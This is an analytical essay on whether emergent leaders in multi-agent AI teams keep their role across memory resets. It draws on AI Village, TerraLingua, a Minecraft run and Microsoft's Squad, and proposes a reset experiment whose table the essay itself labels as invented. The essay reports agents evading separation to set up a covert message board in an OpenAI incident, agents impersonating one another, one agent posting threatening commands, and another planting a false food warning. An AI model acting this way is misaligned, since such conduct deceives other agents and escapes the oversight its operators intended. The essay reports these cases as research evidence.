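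A team that keeps working after a reset can also appear to have kept its leader when it hasn't. The original leader still leads only if it gives new instructions and the others follow them. If they follow another agent's new instructions instead, that agent has become the leader. If the members are only working through a list the original leader wrote before the reset, they are still using its plan, but it no longer leads them.

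Researchers can tell whether a leader or only a plan has survived by waiting until the plan no longer fits the facts. Suppose a team has a list of eight tests, and the third shows that the remaining five are pointless. A leader would replace the list, as agent_2 did within minutes when a result made its queue obsolete. A team that has only the list will run the remaining tests or split into separate projects.

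### Following a leader through the AI Village

The Village seems the best place to look for leadership that survives resets, because its agents restart often and keep memory files for months. But its published records contain no emergent leader that can be followed across restarts.

The closest case is a leader that humans installed. Before Fine-Tuned Leader joined in June 2026, a temporary version spent 12 hours in the Village over three days. AI Digest's profile, *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader*, lists 428 computer actions and 27 messages. Each session allowed up to 40 actions, so it would have restarted about once an hour.

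On its last working day, this leader chose a goal for its group, a small software package for coordinating agents, and assigned each teammate a named task. They finished the package about an hour later. The leader had probably restarted once or twice by then, so it may well have led through a reset. However, its teammates had spent the previous days helping to build it as their leader, so it didn't have to win its position. Its low message count, about two an hour, is therefore weak evidence about whether emergent leaders need to talk. Everything in the profile apart from the counts and quotations comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which AI Digest warns may contain errors.

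AI Digest's team also ran several models in turn under the name Fine-tuned Leader. The first said nothing for eight minutes, the next got stuck repeating a message, and the later versions were based on a larger model. The last version opened the public page that shows the Village live and saw its own screen. It then told the other agents that Fine-tuned Leader was stuck in a loop, as if it were a different agent, and carried on even after Gemini had told it twice that it was describing itself. An agent that can't reliably tell which participant it is may also fail to resume a role described in its own notes.

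Other episodes in the Village are weaker evidence about resets. After the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2, they worked on its interactive fiction game for three days and then began a knowledge base, according to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* Humans had given the winner the right to choose the goal, and every agent sees the current goal when it restarts. The agents could therefore have kept working on the game without remembering anything about DeepSeek-V3.2. The account, again written by a model, doesn't record whether they followed any of its later instructions.

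*Bot on earth?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro once made itself "team coordinator" of a project and ordered Claude Opus 4.1 to stop working on a document. The article doesn't report that anyone obeyed, and the project continued to fail. According to AI Digest's history of the Village, the agents set up a rotating leadership in June 2025. Rotation is a good way to protect a role from memory loss because the team only has to remember whose turn it is. The history doesn't include the leaders' names or any account of what they did.

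Membership changes are a harsher test than resets because the group also loses a departing agent's memory file. Three of the Village's four original agents left within about three weeks of its start in April 2025. The remaining agent and the newcomers continued the original charity fundraiser, and the group collected $1,984 in 38 days. Humans had set the goal, and the history doesn't include a named leader, so we can conclude only that a project can survive the loss of most of its members.

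Memory loss in the Village may also favour agents that talk a lot. A restarting agent automatically sees the recent chat, but it sees evidence of a teammate's ability only if someone mentioned it recently or the agent saved it in its own notes. If one agent wrote 25 of the last 50 messages and a more capable agent wrote two, a teammate that has forgotten both would see much more from the first. If this gives the talkative agent more influence, each reset should make the team a little more likely to follow it. The effect should be weaker on the forum of Wang and colleagues, which shows every author's score.

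Nobody has measured this in the Village. It would depend on what the busy agent posts, since a restarted teammate could see 25 messages of complaints and decide to ignore their author.

### Plans that outlast the agents that wrote them

In TerraLingua, memory loss is permanent because agents die when they run out of energy or reach the end of a fixed lifespan. They can leave behind artefacts, which are written notes placed at a spot on a map. An agent that comes to the same spot reads the note and can edit, pick up or destroy it. One agent left markers along a path for itself, and others later used them to find food.

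Some agents tried to use artefacts to command others. At step 2603 of one run, an agent used a note called "command beacon" to order everyone to report to a certain place and to threaten those who refused. A second order followed nine steps later. Between steps 2664 and 2707, agents left other notes saying that agents should pursue their own goals. At step 2790 another order appeared, with a threat to destroy any unauthorised collaboration. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes the exchange as one agent issuing a directive and others resisting it.

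These notes are evidence of an attempt to lead and of opposition to it. The published examples don't show that any agent went to the place named in the order, and they don't identify who wrote each note. One agent may have persisted in writing all the commands, or it may have died before step 2790 and another agent may have written the last order. The second agent would then be a successor of sorts, or at least someone making the same claim. The *TerraLingua* dataset has been released, so others could look up when each author lived and where agents went after reading the orders.

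Authority that depends on an artefact is also fragile, because the artefact reaches only agents that come to its location and an opponent can rewrite it. Cognizant describes an agent that placed a false food warning to keep others away from food it wanted. An agent that is newly born or has just lost its memory has few ways to tell such a note from honest guidance.

A tendency to take charge might survive in TerraLingua without any artefact. Agents can reproduce, and their offspring inherit their personality traits with small random changes. If some mix of traits makes an agent more likely to give orders, a family line could keep producing agents that try to lead, even if they have never read their ancestors' notes. This is conjecture, but it might be testable with the released data.

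Stored text influences an agent only if the agent uses it. Kozobarich contrasts TerraLingua, where agents reuse artefacts, with the Village, where agents write onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them and compile lessons that they later have to relearn. Agents in the Village can search its whole history but seldom benefit from it. A leader's plan remaining in a shared folder therefore does not show that anyone is following it.

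Computer code avoids this problem, because an agent can follow advice by running a program that applies it, without having read the advice. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents whose instructions let them decide how to divide the work. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent called gyldenia warned the others about a fault in how their software crafted items and explained how to avoid it. A helper function containing the fix appears in 655 programs written by all four agents. An agent that had forgotten gyldenia's message would still have benefited from the fix whenever it used the function.

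A reset would barely affect gyldenia's influence on the team. But one useful warning doesn't make an agent a leader, and the account of the run doesn't identify a leader. Code also preserves a technique better than it preserves an agent's position in the team, since the function would work equally well if nobody knew whose idea it was.

Some developers try to build systems that don't depend on any particular agent surviving. Squad, Microsoft's system for teams of coding agents, has the motto "Don't preserve the agent. Preserve the work." A built-in coordinator decides which agents to start, and each new agent first reads files describing its role, the team's decisions, its own history and the current focus. In the terms of the table, Squad moves nearly everything into the shared record. An agent can be replaced with little loss, but an error in the file of decisions would mislead every agent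 that starts afterwards. Microsoft's account describes the company's own design and doesn't test how well it works.

### A successor that inherited the work

The clearest case of one agent taking over from another comes from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages. The founder of their message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then directed many others. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

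The founder passed on its notes while it still had them, so this is a handover rather than recovery from a reset. The case suggests that a written record can help a new agent take up a leading role, although the founder's endorsement may have mattered as much as the notes. *The Crowd in the Machine* treats the result as an emergent hierarchy but notes that it was fragile and that agents sometimes overwrote one another's work.

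The succession was also vulnerable because any agent on the board could at first post under any name, and impersonation occurred. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. After a memory loss, a signature would let a follower confirm that a message came from the agent named in its notes, but it would not help a leader that had lost its signing key in the reset.

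Activity on the agents' attack fell sharply when the central coordinators' runs ended. But many other agents' runs ended at about the same time, and METR also attributes part of the decline to a lack of useful results. We therefore can't tell from this incident whether the group depended on its leaders, or whether the remaining agents would have found new coordinators if the work had still seemed worthwhile.

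### Resetting a leader on purpose

None of these projects reset an emergent leader and then measured whether the others still followed it. Few teams have a leader, but researchers could run this experiment with just one that does. They could restart that team many times from a saved state, as in the test suggested for agent_2's team, but from a point when its leader is already active. In some copies they would reset the leader, in others they would reset the followers, and in others they would erase the forum.

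The researchers would use two more groups of copies as comparisons. They would leave the first unchanged, because a leader may stop leading without any reset. In the second, they would reset a randomly chosen follower, because any restarted agent needs time to catch up and may disrupt the team.

They should then measure separately how much the leader instructs and how much the others obey:

instructions carried out per hour = instructions given per hour × share carried out

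The table gives invented results for a team whose members carry out about 30 percent of an ordinary teammate's instructions.

| What the researchers do (invented results) | Instructions from the original leader per hour | Share carried out (percent) | Instructions carried out per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Reset the leader | 2 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Reset the followers | 10 | 30 | 3 |
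| Erase the forum | 10 | 75 | 7.5 |

The number of instructions carried out falls steeply in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons, which the last column alone doesn't show. The reset leader hardly gives instructions any more, although its teammates would still follow them, so its own notes had kept it leading. The reset followers treat the leader like anyone else, so its authority depended on what they remembered about it. Erasing the forum has little effect here, though the researchers would have to wait for the agents' next ordinary resets to be sure.

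The experiment should also test whether a leader's notes are enough to make another agent lead. Researchers could give the leader's memory file to another copy of the same model and see whether that copy begins to lead. They would have to change the name in the file, or the new agent might conclude that it should follow the old leader. If the others accepted the new agent's plans only when it also posted under the old leader's name, their memories of that name would matter too.

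To test whether leadership comes from an agent's disposition, the researchers would reset every agent and erase the forum. If a leader emerged again in a team of five identical copies, it should be the former leader about one time in five. If the former leader took charge in 12 of 20 restarts instead of the expected four, the likely cause would be some feature that survived the reset, such as its number or its place on the list. In a team of different models, the cause could also be the model's own tendency to take charge.

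Resetting only the followers would also help show whether agents lead through competence or talk. The followers would not remember the leader's past success or posts, and researchers could control what they see next by hiding the old posts and limiting the number of new ones from the leader. If the leader soon won its followers back, frequent posting couldn't be the reason. If another agent took its place, researchers could check whether that agent had the best score, posted the most or was simply the first to offer a plan.

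A hundred restarts of agent_2's team from a saved run would provide good evidence about what kept agent_2 in charge, but only for one leader, one team and one task. More restarts wouldn't reveal whether agent_2 led for unusual reasons. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with leaders from several teams, preferably on tasks other than the groundwater problem.
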